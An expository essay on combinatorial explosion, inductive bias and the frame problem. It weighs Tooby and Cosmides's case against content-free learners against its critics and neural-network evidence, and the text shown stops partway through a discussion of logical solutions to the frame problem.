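# Combinatorial explosion, the frame problem and the case against general-purpose learners

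## The problem of learning when too much is possible

Combinatorial explosion is the steep growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gains parts, such as features to notice, choices to make or steps in a plan. The frame problem, in the broad sense philosophers use, is the related problem of how a system that reasons about the world can find the facts that matter to a task without examining every fact it has. Both bear on the old question of how much a mind must already have in place before it can learn anything.

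The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides were two founders of evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they argued that a learner with no built-in knowledge of particular subjects would face too many possibilities to learn anything. Engineers have since built neural networks that start from random numbers and learn to translate languages, recognise faces and prove theorems. Whether these networks refute the argument, as they appear to, depends on what counts as built in, as a small example shows.

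### Five facts about a mushroom

Suppose a newcomer wants to know which local mushrooms are safe to eat, and notes five things about each: whether the cap is red, whether the stem has a ring, whether the gills are white, whether it grows on wood, and whether it smells of almonds. Five yes/no features allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 kinds of mushroom. A rule for telling safe from poisonous must classify each of the 32 kinds as one or the other, so there are 2^32 possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. The set of all rules a learner could adopt is its hypothesis space. The newcomer hasn't excluded any rules yet, so the hypothesis space contains all 4.3 billion.

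A reliable laboratory now reports on sixteen of the kinds. Each report eliminates half of the remaining rules, so after sixteen reports 2^16, or 65,536, are left. More than 99.99 per cent of the rules have been eliminated, but those left are evenly split on a seventeenth kind that the laboratory has not tested, with 32,768 classifying it as safe and 32,768 as poisonous.

The tie would occur whatever the laboratory found, even if all sixteen kinds were safe. If a rule fits the sixteen reports, reversing just its verdict on the seventeenth kind produces another rule that fits them equally well. The surviving rules therefore come in pairs that differ only over that untested mushroom. More testing leaves the same tie over any kind still untested. After 31 reports, two rules are left, and they disagree about the last mushroom. Data eliminate the rules that conflict with them but give no reason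 to prefer one remaining rule to another, so a learner with nothing else to go on has to see every case, which leaves nothing to predict.

Five inputs is also a very small problem. The number of input patterns doubles with each added feature, and the number of rules is 2 raised to the number of patterns:

| Yes/no inputs | Input patterns | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
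| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10^308 |

A black-and-white picture ten pixels wide and ten high has 100 yes/no inputs and about 10^30 possible patterns, so nobody will ever see more than a tiny fraction of them. Learning words raises the same difficulty. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026) repeats a famous example from philosophy in which someone points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word might mean the rabbit, its ear or its whisker, and the pointing is consistent with all of these, yet children tend to settle on the whole animal.

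A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. The term does not imply prejudice or error. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the examples, and proved that a learner without bias can do no better than memorise.

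One way to give the newcomer a bias is to shrink the hypothesis space. If rules can depend on at most one feature, only twelve remain. These are "always safe", "always poisonous", and two for each feature, such as "safe if it grows on wood" and "safe if it does not". Four well-chosen tests are enough to pick out one of the twelve. But a newcomer with this restriction can never learn that the safe mushrooms are those that grow on wood and lack a ring.

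The other way is to keep all 4.3 billion rules and prefer some of them. Suppose a newcomer prefers rules that are short to state, and all sixteen reports fit "safe if it grows on wood". The newcomer will adopt that rule and can use it to judge the sixteen untested kinds. If a later report contradicts it, the newcomer can switch to a longer rule. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such preferences soft inductive biases and illustrates them with curve fitting. A polynomial with powers up to x^15 can pass through almost any handful of points, but it usually swings wildly between them. Wilson adds a penalty that grows with the power of each term, so that the curve stays straight if the points lie on a line and uses higher powers only when lower ones fit poorly. On three problems of differing complexity, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as both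 a quadratic and the same polynomial without the penalty, at every training set size he tried.

Large neural networks seem to rely more on soft preferences for some rules over others than on hard limits on which rules they can represent. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on an earlier article about language models, makes this point and adds that it surprised even specialists in learning theory. The number of rules a network could represent is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn.

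### Content-free and domain-general

A preference for short rules is an inductive bias that can apply to any subject, while "go by what it grows on" is a bias specifically about mushrooms. The five-input example proves that a learner needs some bias, but not that the bias must be about the subject being learned. Much of the dispute over Tooby and Cosmides is about whether it must be.

The gap is narrower than it looks, though, because what counts as a short rule depends on the vocabulary for stating rules. In the example, somebody had already chosen the five features. A newcomer who had noted the day of the week and the colour of the basket could always prefer short rules and still learn nothing useful.

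A content-free learner starts with no knowledge or procedures specific to any subject. It may still have an inductive bias, provided the bias is neutral between subjects. Domain-specific structure, which such a learner lacks, consists of knowledge or procedures that exist before learning and fit one kind of problem, such as faces or grammar. A domain-general mechanism is one not dedicated to a single kind of problem, whatever knowledge it has available.

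Tooby and Cosmides treat "content-free" and "domain-general" as labels for the same idea, but the philosopher Richard Samuels objected that they are two different ideas. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels (1998) describes a possible mind, the "Library Model", in which general-purpose reasoning draws on a stock of innate information about particular subjects. A forager with a good mushroom guide works in roughly this way. The guide covers only mushrooms, but the forager could use the same reading and reasoning skills on a railway timetable. Such a mind has domain-general machinery but is far from content-free. It also does not need modules, the evolved mechanisms, each specialised for one kind of problem, that evolutionary psychologists think make up the mind.

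According to *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024), all sides of the debate over innate ideas accepted some innate apparatus but disagreed about how much there is and whether it is specific to particular domains. The term "general learner" has several meanings, and evidence that a learner is general in one sense is not evidence that it is general in another. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, point out that the term can mean a learner without biases, which cannot exist; a learner that could acquire any language given enough training; an ordinary off-the-shelf model; or a learner that handles language by the same means as everything else.

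### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function to the total and passes the answer on. For the mushrooms, five numbers would go in (1 for yes, 0 for no) and one would come out, near 1 for safe and near 0 for poisonous. The weights start at random values, so the first answers are worthless.

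Training needs a measure of how wrong the answers are, called the loss. Gradient descent then improves the weights in many small steps. For each weight it works out the slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

An algorithm called backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights together, using only a few times as much computation as running the network once. A network with a thousand weights needs a thousand slopes per step, even if it could represent billions of rules.

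So a network trained by gradient descent never lists its hypotheses. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, contrasts this with methods that require somebody to specify a hypothesis space and then score whole hypotheses against the evidence. Gradient descent scores the current weights on individual examples and adjusts those weights. Like someone walking downhill in fog, it needs only the local slope, and it gets stuck where the ground is flat or slopes the wrong way.

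Following a slope avoids a search through 4.3 billion rules, but it doesn't remove the tie between rules that fit the reports equally well. A network that has fitted the sixteen laboratory reports will still classify the seventeenth mushroom, and its answer depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the path of its training, because the reports don't determine it. Tenenbaum and McCoy make the general point that a network's inductive bias lies partly in which weight settings it can readily reach from where it starts.

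Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017 in which each position in the input draws on the others through learned weights. Their training begins with pretraining, a long stage on a very large body of text. The usual task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and since the text contains the right answer, nobody has to label anything. Tenenbaum and McCoy put the amount of text at billions or trillions of words, compared with the tens of millions from which a child learns a first language. Further training on narrower tasks usually follows.

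Rothschild insists on separating training from later use. When someone gives a finished model a new puzzle, its weights normally stay fixed and it applies what it learned in training, so by then it is clearly not content-free. The untrained network is a better candidate for a content-free learner, but Rothschild is cautious even there. One training method works for vision, language and games, which shows that the method is general but not that the networks lack biases suited to each.

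### Escape and relocation

When a learner succeeds despite an explosion of possibilities, something has narrowed them. To explain the success, we have to identify whether the narrowing came from the learner, the data, the amount of computation or choices made by the people who built the system. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) says that bias enters a model through its architecture, the training algorithm and the handling of the training data. Computation matters too, because a learner with little to guide it can sometimes make up for that by trying more possibilities. Tooby and Cosmides themselves accept this, but only with a great deal of computation.

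The people who design language models are easy to overlook because their work is over before training starts. Chemla and Nefdt argue that these models go through two rounds of optimisation. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of each model, while laboratories try out large numbers of designs and keep only those that score well on language tests. They estimate that companies and universities have tested millions of models. A transformer that learns English well has been selected in this way, so we can infer little from its success about how a randomly chosen design would have done.

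A learner that succeeds in this way may have escaped the problem or relocated it. It escapes if it finds a good rule with the resources it has, without help from anything that had already solved the hard part. Succeeding through a preference for short rules or through extra computing time would count as escape. The problem is relocated if another process, such as evolution, engineering or the making of the data, solved the hard part for the learner. To distinguish the two, one can trace whatever narrowed the possibilities back to its origin and check whether the process that produced it had to deal with the same excess of possibilities.

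Suppose a neighbour tells the newcomer to go by what the mushroom grows on and ignore the rest. The newcomer then needs only two tests, one on a mushroom from wood and one on a mushroom from soil. But somebody had to discover that the other four features are irrelevant, probably over many meals, a few of them fatal. The newcomer avoids the problem only because others have already solved it. If the newcomer had inferred the rule from sixteen reports and a preference for short rules, that would be much closer to escaping the problem, though somebody still chose the five features.

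Tooby and Cosmides say outright that a programmer or natural selection can supply what a learner lacks. A learner would therefore count against their argument if it escaped the problem of too many possibilities, but not if it only shifted that problem to a programmer or natural selection.

A network that learns grammar from ordinary text has hardly any unfair advantage, since most of that text wasn't written to train machines, and children also learn grammar from people who already speak. The text gives it more help in learning about the world, because the writers had already decided which facts were worth recording.

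The verdict can also depend on what one counts as part of the learner, as an experiment by Tenenbaum and McCoy illustrates. In one task, a network had to learn to produce sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as 5, 42, 5, 42. Each number was drawn from 0 to 99, giving 10,000 possible tasks. A slow outer round of training adjusted the network's starting weights so that it could learn any one of these tasks in a single step. Networks of the same design with random starting weights could not do this even in five steps, and neither could networks conventionally pretrained on the same amount of data from the same family of tasks. Given much longer training, both kinds of network learned the tasks perfectly.

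The tuned network, considered alone as a learner that needs one step, is a clear case of relocation, because the outer training had already found what the tasks have in common. But if the outer training counts as part of the learner, the whole system starts from random weights and a procedure that contains nothing about alternating numbers. The narrowing then comes from computation and from examples that the experimenters generated with a simple formula.

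## The argument of Tooby and Cosmides, step by step

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides wrote about people rather than machines, and attacked a view they called the Standard Social Science Model. On this view, a child begins life with a few general abilities, such as learning and reasoning, and takes nearly everything else in its mind from the surrounding culture. Its proponents tended to see generality as a strength, because they thought a mind that evolution had not specialized could adapt to whatever it encountered.

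Tooby and Cosmides replied that the word "flexible" covers two different things. A lump of clay is flexible because it can take any shape. An animal that changes its behaviour to suit its situation also needs a goal, such as finding food, and a way to work out which response will achieve that goal in that situation. Most of the things an animal could do would kill it within hours, days or weeks, so the capacity to vary is dangerous without something to guide it. Their argument is about what that guide must contain.

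### From too many possibilities to many modules

Two years later Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, restated the case more briefly and in stronger terms. The argument of the two texts runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature that acts or learns faces far more possible actions and hypotheses than it could ever examine.
2. Only a tiny share of the actions will keep it alive, and only a tiny share of the hypotheses are any use to it, so choosing at random fails.
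3. The evidence of its senses does not settle the matter, because infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of observations.
4. It must therefore already have something that rules out most of the possibilities.
5. A content-free mechanism has only those methods that work on every kind of problem, and they are too few and too weak to rule out enough.
6. Experience cannot supply what is missing, because the creature needs it before it can learn from experience.
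7. The missing structure must therefore be there from the start. In a machine a programmer can put it there, but in an animal only natural selection can.
8. Human beings solve many kinds of problem, which call for different methods and have different standards of success.

The conclusion is that the human mind contains a large number of evolved mechanisms, each specialised for its own kind of problem.

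The mushroom example supports steps 3 and 4. The argument depends on steps 5 to 8 to get from the need for some bias to a mind full of modules, and most critics attack those steps.

### An hour of choices

To illustrate the first step, Tooby and Cosmides imagine a person who can do one of 100 things each minute, such as raise an arm, close a hand or toss a book. They regard 100 as a gross underestimate. Even so, the person has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a million after three and a trillion after six. After an hour the number is 100^60, or 10^120. A computer checking a billion billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36 by now.

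Nobody can work out where every sequence leads and then pick the best. Tooby and Cosmides infer that people must rule out nearly all of them without fully considering them, and ask what principles let us do this and still act better than at random. The arithmetic shows that something must cut the possibilities down, but that could be knowledge of particular subjects or a principle that applies to all subjects.

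Learning poses the same difficulty. Any finite sample of sentences fits infinitely many grammars, and any pattern of light reaching the eye fits infinitely many arrangements of objects. Errors also matter for an animal, because one that fails to pick out a half-hidden predator is unlikely to leave descendants.

### Why wider problems leave fewer methods

The fifth step rests on the argument that a mechanism for a narrow class of problems can use more methods, because those problems have more in common. For example, a frog catches insects with the help of a detector in its retina. The detector can be simple because insects resemble one another in ways that animals or objects in general do not.

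A method that works on every problem in a wide class also works on every problem in any narrower class inside it, but a method that works on the narrower class may fail on the wider one. As the class grows, some methods drop out and no new ones come in. Tooby and Cosmides call this logically inevitable, which is correct as a point about sets. A perfectly general problem-solver could rely only on what holds "in any conceivable universe", which is almost nothing.

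It is less clear what follows, because the argument concerns the number of methods and not their quality. A thousand tricks for catching insects may drop out as the class of problems widens, and the one method left may still be good. Gradient descent, for example, works for vision, language and games. A general method can also produce specialised ones. Collecting examples and adjusting until the errors shrink applies to both faces and grammar, and it produces a different skill in each case.

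A real learner also doesn't have to cope with every conceivable universe. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, discuss classical conditioning, by which Pavlov's dogs came to expect food at the sound of a bell. Animals can link a very wide range of events that follow one another closely and reliably. This learning is biased towards a world in which causes come before their effects, usually shortly before, rather than towards particular things such as bells or food. Some learning is more specialised. A rat that feels ill will associate the illness with something it ate, even after a long delay, and not with a more recent light or sound. But ordinary conditioning falls between knowing about insects and knowing nothing, and the argument about classes barely covers that middle ground.

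Tooby and Cosmides add that a mind can use specialised and general methods together. When it sees a face, it can apply methods for faces, methods for objects and general methods of forming associations, all at once. A mind with both kinds of method should therefore do at least as well as one with general methods alone. This is a good reason to expect evolution to have added specialised mechanisms wherever they increased fitness overall, but it doesn't prove that general mechanisms fail without them.

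### Where the first frames come from

A learner also has to divide up the world before it can gather evidence about it. Tooby and Cosmides borrow the term "frame" from artificial intelligence for a structure that sorts a situation into kinds of things, relates them to one another, and specifies what one can do with them and what counts as success. They call the failure of systems without such structures "the frame problem", though the term first meant something else. With a frame for physical objects, an observer at a football match sees solid bodies that move as wholes and cannot pass through one another. With a frame for coalitions, the same observer receives the same light but sees two teams, each trying to thwart the other.

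Tooby and Cosmides conclude that the first frames must come from the architecture, the design a learner starts with. The world doesn't come labelled with the right categories, and a learner with no categories can't begin to find out which are best. They found support in the artificial intelligence of their day. Programmers had discovered that even a program for moving a few blocks around needed a detailed model of its task, either as procedures fitted to the task or as stored representations of it.

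A learner does have to start with something, but this reasoning doesn't establish how much, or how closely it must fit a particular subject. Tooby and Cosmides allow for "frame-builders" that construct further frames, so the initial set could in principle be small. A neural network also starts with a layout and a measure of error. Whether these amount to knowledge of a subject has to be decided case by case.

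Tooby and Cosmides argue that a theory in which children get their frames from other people must also explain how those people came by correct information. Without that explanation, they call the theory a shell game, since there is no advantage in imitating someone who is equally ignorant. The same question arises for a language model that learns from human writing. A reasonable answer is that people found out a great deal by investigating the world, but then the model inherited their results rather than discovering them itself.

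A further argument for built-in structure, which does not depend on the number of possibilities, is that some things are too hard to learn from one person's experience. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, use the example of food in pregnancy. Some plant toxins that an adult liver handles easily can harm an embryo. A woman could hardly work out from her own experience which foods to avoid, because she takes in thousands of compounds every day, she may not notice an early miscarriage, and a birth defect could have many causes. But over thousands of generations, selection could favour women whose nausea kept them away from harmful foods.

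This argument is strong where it applies because one lifetime can reveal so little. A learner with records of many lives can find out more. Medical researchers can discover which foods harm embryos by comparing thousands of pregnancies, and a network trained on their reports can learn which foods these are without having evolved nausea.

### A prediction and a concession

Two short passages in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* apply directly to machines. In one, Tooby and Cosmides remarked that every decade or so some new technology revives the hope of a mind without built-in content. Their examples include wax impressions, telephone switchboards, digital computers, holograms and "parallel-distributed processing", a name for the neural networks of the 1980s. They predicted that each would meet the same obstacle, because the need for content-specific structure is a matter of logic.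 They thought that researchers in connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks, were already finding this out, and they cited work that included a critique of a network that learned English past tenses.

Under this prediction, neural networks can succeed, but any that do will turn out to have structure suited to their subject. This is hard to test, since anyone who looks closely enough at a successful network is likely to find something in it that suits the task. A useful test has to establish where that structure was before training. If networks of one design, starting from random weights, learned many unrelated subjects from data that nobody had prepared with those subjects in mind, the prediction would be wrong. It would hold if each success depended on a design or data that people had already fitted to the subject.

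After arguing that generality strips a system of useful structure, Tooby and Cosmides concede in the other passage that more computation can sometimes make up for the loss, though it takes a correspondingly large amount. They don't expect this to help much, because the number of alternatives grows exponentially. With the 100 options a minute in their example, a machine that checks every sequence needs 100 times as much computing power to look one minute further ahead, so a machine a million times faster would gain only three minutes.

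So the concession is little help to a learner that checks possibilities one by one, but it could greatly help one that doesn't have to, because the computation such a learner needs may grow far more slowly than the number of possibilities. Cosmides and Tooby also argue that a general mechanism could not solve an ordinary biological problem in the time the organism has. An animal that takes too long to find food starves, whereas a company training a neural network can wait for weeks and buy more computers.

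### Three claims of different strength

The two authors make at least three claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that nothing can be learned without bias. Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, argue that a blank slate would by definition have to "entertain all possible hypotheses equally", including the hypothesis that objects behave like droplets of mercury. By two and a half months, however, infants treat a surface that holds together and moves as a unit as a single object, whatever its colour or texture. The claim about bias is correct, but it has few opponents. Even Chiappe and MacDonald, who defend general mechanisms, accept that humans could not have evolved solely as general-purpose problem-solvers.

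A stronger claim is that a learner with only general biases would be too slow. Logic can't settle this, because the answer depends on the problem, the amount of data, the method of learning and the time available. The concession about computation applies to this claim. Someone can accept the claim about bias but reject the claim about speed by holding, for example, that a preference for simple rules is enough for most purposes.

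The strongest claim is that the human mind consists largely of evolved modules. It could be false of people even if the other two claims were true of every learner. The claim about speed is not enough to support it, since a mind could have plenty of subject-specific structure in some other form. Much of the further support comes from biology. Cosmides and Tooby argue, for instance, that no single standard of success covers both choosing food and choosing a mate, so evolution had to build separate mechanisms for them.

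Tooby and Cosmides do not keep the three claims separate. In 1992 they said their arguments ruled out every version of the Standard Social Science Model as usually presented, as well as the extreme case of a mind with no content at all. In 1994 they called it "in principle impossible" for a human psychology with only domain-general mechanisms to have evolved. By 2007 Ermer and colleagues were arguing that combinatorial explosion paralyses even moderately general systems, and that adding a few constraints to a general system would not help. All of these positions go well beyond the claim about bias. The explosion argument supports them only if general methods cannot narrow the possibilities fast enough.

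### Must a general learner consider everything?

The most explicit attempt to show this is two sentences in the 1994 text. Cosmides and Tooby write that a domain-general system lacks any content that could guide it towards a solution, so it "must evaluate all alternatives it can define". If this were true, there would be too many alternatives for the system to evaluate.

The conclusion does not follow from the number of sequences alone. Suppose a lock has 60 dials, each numbered from 1 to 100. It has 100^60 combinations, the same as the number of possible sequences in the hour of behaviour. If the lock opens only when all 60 dials are right and gives no sign before that, a burglar can do no better than try the combinations one by one. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, the burglar can set them one at a time and needs at most 100 × 60 = 6,000 trials. Both locks have the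 same number of combinations, but only the second gives a sign when an answer is partly correct.

The burglar who listens for clicks has no innate knowledge of the lock, and the same method works on any problem where one can detect partial success. Gradient descent works this way, using the slope of the error instead of clicks. It is general, and it evaluates only a tiny fraction of the alternatives.

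Cosmides and Tooby could fairly reply that a learner has to recognise a click as progress. It needs a measure of error before it can reduce that error, and they think evolution had to build in separate measures for different tasks. But that is an argument about goals and standards, and it would hold even if there were only a few alternatives. The inference from "general" to "must evaluate everything" holds only for problems that give no useful feedback along the way, like the silent lock.

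Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, presents a later version of the argument that is meant to close the gap, with premises taken from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. In this version, the mind works by computation, and its computations must be tractable, meaning that a mind with limited time and memory can carry them out. To be tractable, they must be encapsulated, so the mind consists wholly or largely of modules.

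The argument depends on what "encapsulated" means. Usually, an encapsulated mechanism is one that can't draw on information outside its own store. Carruthers also allows a weaker sense, in which a mechanism may consult anything in the mind, as long as its search methods and stopping rules make it finish after consulting only a little. A general mechanism could use the stopping rule "take the first option that is good enough" to choose restaurants, chess moves or proofs. If encapsulation in the weaker sense is enough for tractability, a general mechanism can be tractable too, and the argument no longer favours specialised ones. If the premise requires the stronger sense, frugal search methods are a reason to doubt it.

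### Samuels and the innate library

Samuels argues that even if the explosion argument succeeds and the mind needs a great deal of built-in structure, this would not show that the structure consists of modules. He distinguishes "domain-general" from "content-free" mechanisms. A mind made up of content-free mechanisms would be a blank slate, but one made up of domain-general mechanisms could still hold a vast amount of innate information.

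In his Library Model, the mind is well stocked in this way. It may have modules for seeing, hearing and language, but it has none for reasoning or forming beliefs. The innate bodies of knowledge in its library contain information that can be true or false. Unlike modules, they do nothing until some mechanism uses that information.

Cosmides and Tooby gave three reasons in 1994 why a domain-general mind could not have survived, and Samuels answers each in the same way. One was that standards of success differ between tasks, but a general mechanism could have innate knowledge of the various standards. Another was that no individual could learn certain vital relationships from experience. Their example was a rule from evolutionary biology, by which helping a relative pays if

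cost to the helper < relatedness × benefit to the relative

where relatedness is ½ for a full brother or sister. A general mechanism could have innate knowledge of this rule as well. The last reason was combinatorial explosion, and here too a general mechanism could have innate knowledge that limits its search. All three reasons show at most that a mind needs information about particular subjects, which a library can hold as well as a module can.

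Samuels finds a similar slip in Cosmides and Tooby's claim that a jack of all trades is master of none. They say that two different problems usually call for two specialised solutions. Samuels agrees that specialised mechanisms would usually beat one that treated every problem alike. But the general machinery in his model treats problems differently, because it consults different knowledge about each, and nobody has shown that modules would beat that. Tooby and Cosmides had allowed for this in their remarks on artificial intelligence, because one of the two forms the programmers' models took, stored representations of the task, is in effect a library.

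Samuels claims only that the evidence of the time could not distinguish the Library Model from a mind made of modules, not that the Library Model is true. His example is understanding other people's thoughts. Adolescents and adults with autism often fail tests that ask where someone with a false belief will look for an object, even if their intelligence is in the normal range. People with Williams syndrome, whose IQ is typically in the 50s or 60s, usually pass them. These results fit both a module for understanding minds and a body of knowledge about minds, since either could be impaired in autism and intact in Williams syndrome.

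Carruthers, who commented on a draft, objected that a general mechanism should take a long time to go through everything we know about other minds, yet we read people quickly. Samuels answered that chess players also draw on a lot of knowledge quickly, and that nobody thinks they have an evolved chess module. He added that the brain probably consults many items of knowledge at once, so knowing more need not slow thinking down. His reply shows that fast retrieval is possible, but doesn't explain how the reasoner picks out the few relevant items from so many.

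Samuels's reply weakens the claim about modules but not the claim about speed. It doesn't support the blank slate either, because the library is innate. A trained language model resembles the Library Model in some ways, since it applies one mechanism and a great deal of knowledge to almost any subject, but it acquired that knowledge in training. Samuels explains how a general mechanism could use a library without being paralysed. For neural networks, it is harder to explain how a learner that started without a library could have built one.

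### How general mechanisms could have evolved

Chiappe and MacDonald want general mechanisms to do more than read from an innate library, so they have to explain how evolution could have favoured such mechanisms. They start with motives such as hunger. A hungry child has an evolved motive to eat but no ready-made way to get food. The child can cry for a caregiver, repeat what worked last time, copy someone who is eating or think up a plan, and it can tell whether it has succeeded by whether its hunger eases. Any ability that helps to satisfy the motive will tend to help the child survive, so natural selection can favour that ability, however general it is.

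Chiappe and MacDonald overstate the case when they say that the motive also prevents combinatorial explosion. Hunger supplies a goal and a test of success. If the test came only after an hour of behaviour, the child would be like the burglar with the silent lock. The child does better because success often comes in stages, as when a caregiver looks up and then comes over, and because the child can start from what worked before. Still, the account suggests that a little built-in content might be enough. Evolution would have to supply a modest number of wants, and learning could supply many of the ways to satisfy them.

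Tooby and Cosmides hold that natural selection can build a complex mechanism only in response to conditions that recur over many generations. Chiappe and MacDonald also object that the environment in which humans evolved was itself unstable. Pollen from Europe shows repeated changes from dense forest to cold steppe and back over the past million years, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. They argue that the ability to solve unfamiliar problems was an advantage in such a world, and they note that the largest increases in human brain size coincided with the largest swings in climate. That is suggestive, though many other things changed over the same period.

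Their evidence that animals can solve unfamiliar problems is more direct. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on long strings. To reach it, a raven had to pull up a length of string with its beak, hold it down with a foot, and repeat this several times. Some ravens suddenly did this soon after they first met the problem, without long trial and error. The individual movements may well be innate, but the birds' ancestors had no need to put them together in this order. For people, Chiappe and MacDonald point to a correlation of 0.77 between scores on a test of abstract patterns and scores on a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs. Both tasks require a person to keep several goals in mind but otherwise have little in common, so the correlation suggests a general ability to manage goals.

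The findings count against a mind in which every problem has its own module and no mechanism works across problems. Neither finding shows that general mechanisms could manage alone, since the ravens had innate movements to combine and the people had a lifetime of experience.

### General mechanisms among specialised ones

Tooby and Cosmides never proposed quite such a mind. They accepted in 1992 that people have some relatively general abilities, but argued that these work because specialised mechanisms surround them. Their example is imitation, which can pass on almost any skill. To imitate an adult usefully, a child has to interpret what the adult is doing, and they think specialised mechanisms for understanding other people make this possible. They argue that adding specialised mechanisms makes general ones more useful, because the specialised ones pick out the important relationships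 before general reasoning begins. Ermer and colleagues likewise think that the mind probably contains some programs with little content, but that these can guide behaviour well only when they work alongside many programs with a lot of content.

This is a reasonable picture of human beings, and it makes the position harder to refute, because evidence that people have a general ability no longer counts against it. A general mechanism that did well without specialised ones would count against it, but the two are very hard to separate in an adult human. A neural network is a better test because its builders know what they put in.

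In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed class of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. They consider it a profound puzzle how improvisational intelligence could have evolved. Their tentative answer is that it comes from combining many specialised mechanisms with a "scope syntax", a set of procedures that regulate how the mind uses information that holds only in some places, at some times or in someone's opinion. Such procedures would let a person reason about what John believes without coming to believe it too. Chiappe and MacDonald agree that this ability matters, but they point out that it works on beliefs about any subject, which makes it a domain-general mechanism. If they are right, Cosmides and Tooby's account of how modules produce general intelligence includes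 a general mechanism.

Other evolutionary psychologists reply that the critics have the wrong idea of a module. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor described modules as fast, automatic devices with access to very little information. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, instead define a module as any mechanism with a specialised function. Its domain can be any class of inputs that the mechanism recognises by their form, not just a subject such as food or faces. They say that one can ask what any system in the brain is specialised to do, from the cells that detect edges to working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time. Chiappe and MacDonald use working memory as their leading example of a general mechanism.

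With this definition, much of the disagreement is about words, but the definition also weakens the link between modules and combinatorial explosion. Barrett and Kurzban explain that narrow mechanisms avoid the explosion because they can embody information about the problem they solve. Working memory may be specialised for holding information, but that gives it no information about mushrooms, mates or grammar. A mind could be full of modules in this sense and still have too many possibilities to consider.

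Even if the mind consists of modules with a great deal of built-in knowledge about their problems, evolution had to find those modules among all the designs it could have produced. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that massive modularity moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution without solving it. Tooby and Cosmides had made much the same complaint about theories that attribute the mind's knowledge to culture.

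## The frame problem and the question of what is relevant

Tooby and Cosmides claimed that only built-in content can overcome the frame problem and combinatorial explosion. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* lists "rules of relevance" for particular subjects among the things a general mechanism lacks. By 1992, however, people were using "frame problem" for several different difficulties. Researchers have more or less solved the original one, and another is as much a problem for a modular mind as for a general learner.

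### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based artificial intelligence, described the original frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program to prove, from a list of logical statements, that a series of actions would achieve a goal. In one example, a person looks up a phone number, dials it and starts a conversation. They could not complete the proof until they added the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the phone book.

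*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses two rules to illustrate the problem. Painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue in the house, then moves it to the garden. From the two rules, a program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving the object changed its colour. The programmer has to add statements, called frame axioms, that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

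Two actions and two properties need only two frame axioms. But a household robot with 20 actions and 50 properties has 20 × 50 = 1,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes two properties, 40 of those pairs are effects, and each of the other 960 needs a frame axiom. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the number of axioms at about twice the number of actions times the number of properties, because they count one axiom for a property staying true and another for it staying false. The technical frame problem is how to express in logic what each action leaves unchanged without writing a separate axiom for every case.

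The technical frame problem is not a case of combinatorial explosion. A thousand axioms are tedious to write, but their number grows only as the product of the number of actions and the number of properties, so doubling both multiplies it by four. In Tooby and Cosmides's hour of behaviour, by contrast, each extra minute multiplies the number of possible sequences by 100.

### How logicians solved it

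The obvious remedy is to assume that nothing changes unless there is a reason to think it does. Classical logic cannot express this assumption because its conclusions still hold when premises are added. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

Some early attempts failed on very simple stories. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* describes McCarthy's proposal to prefer the account of events with the fewest abnormal changes. In 1987 two researchers at Yale tested it on a story about a man called Fred and an unloaded gun. Someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred, who should die. But the theory also allowed a version in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. This version adds one abnormal change, the unloading, but avoids another, Fred's death, so a preference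 for fewer abnormalities could not rule it out.

The logician Raymond Reiter had proposed a different default rule in 1980, but for years nobody tried it on a specific example. In 1987, researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already worked in much the same way. Lifschitz gives a Prolog program of six short statements in which Alice is in a room, Bob is outside, and Bob enters. The program correctly derives that both are now in the room, without a specific statement that Bob's arrival leaves Alice where she was.

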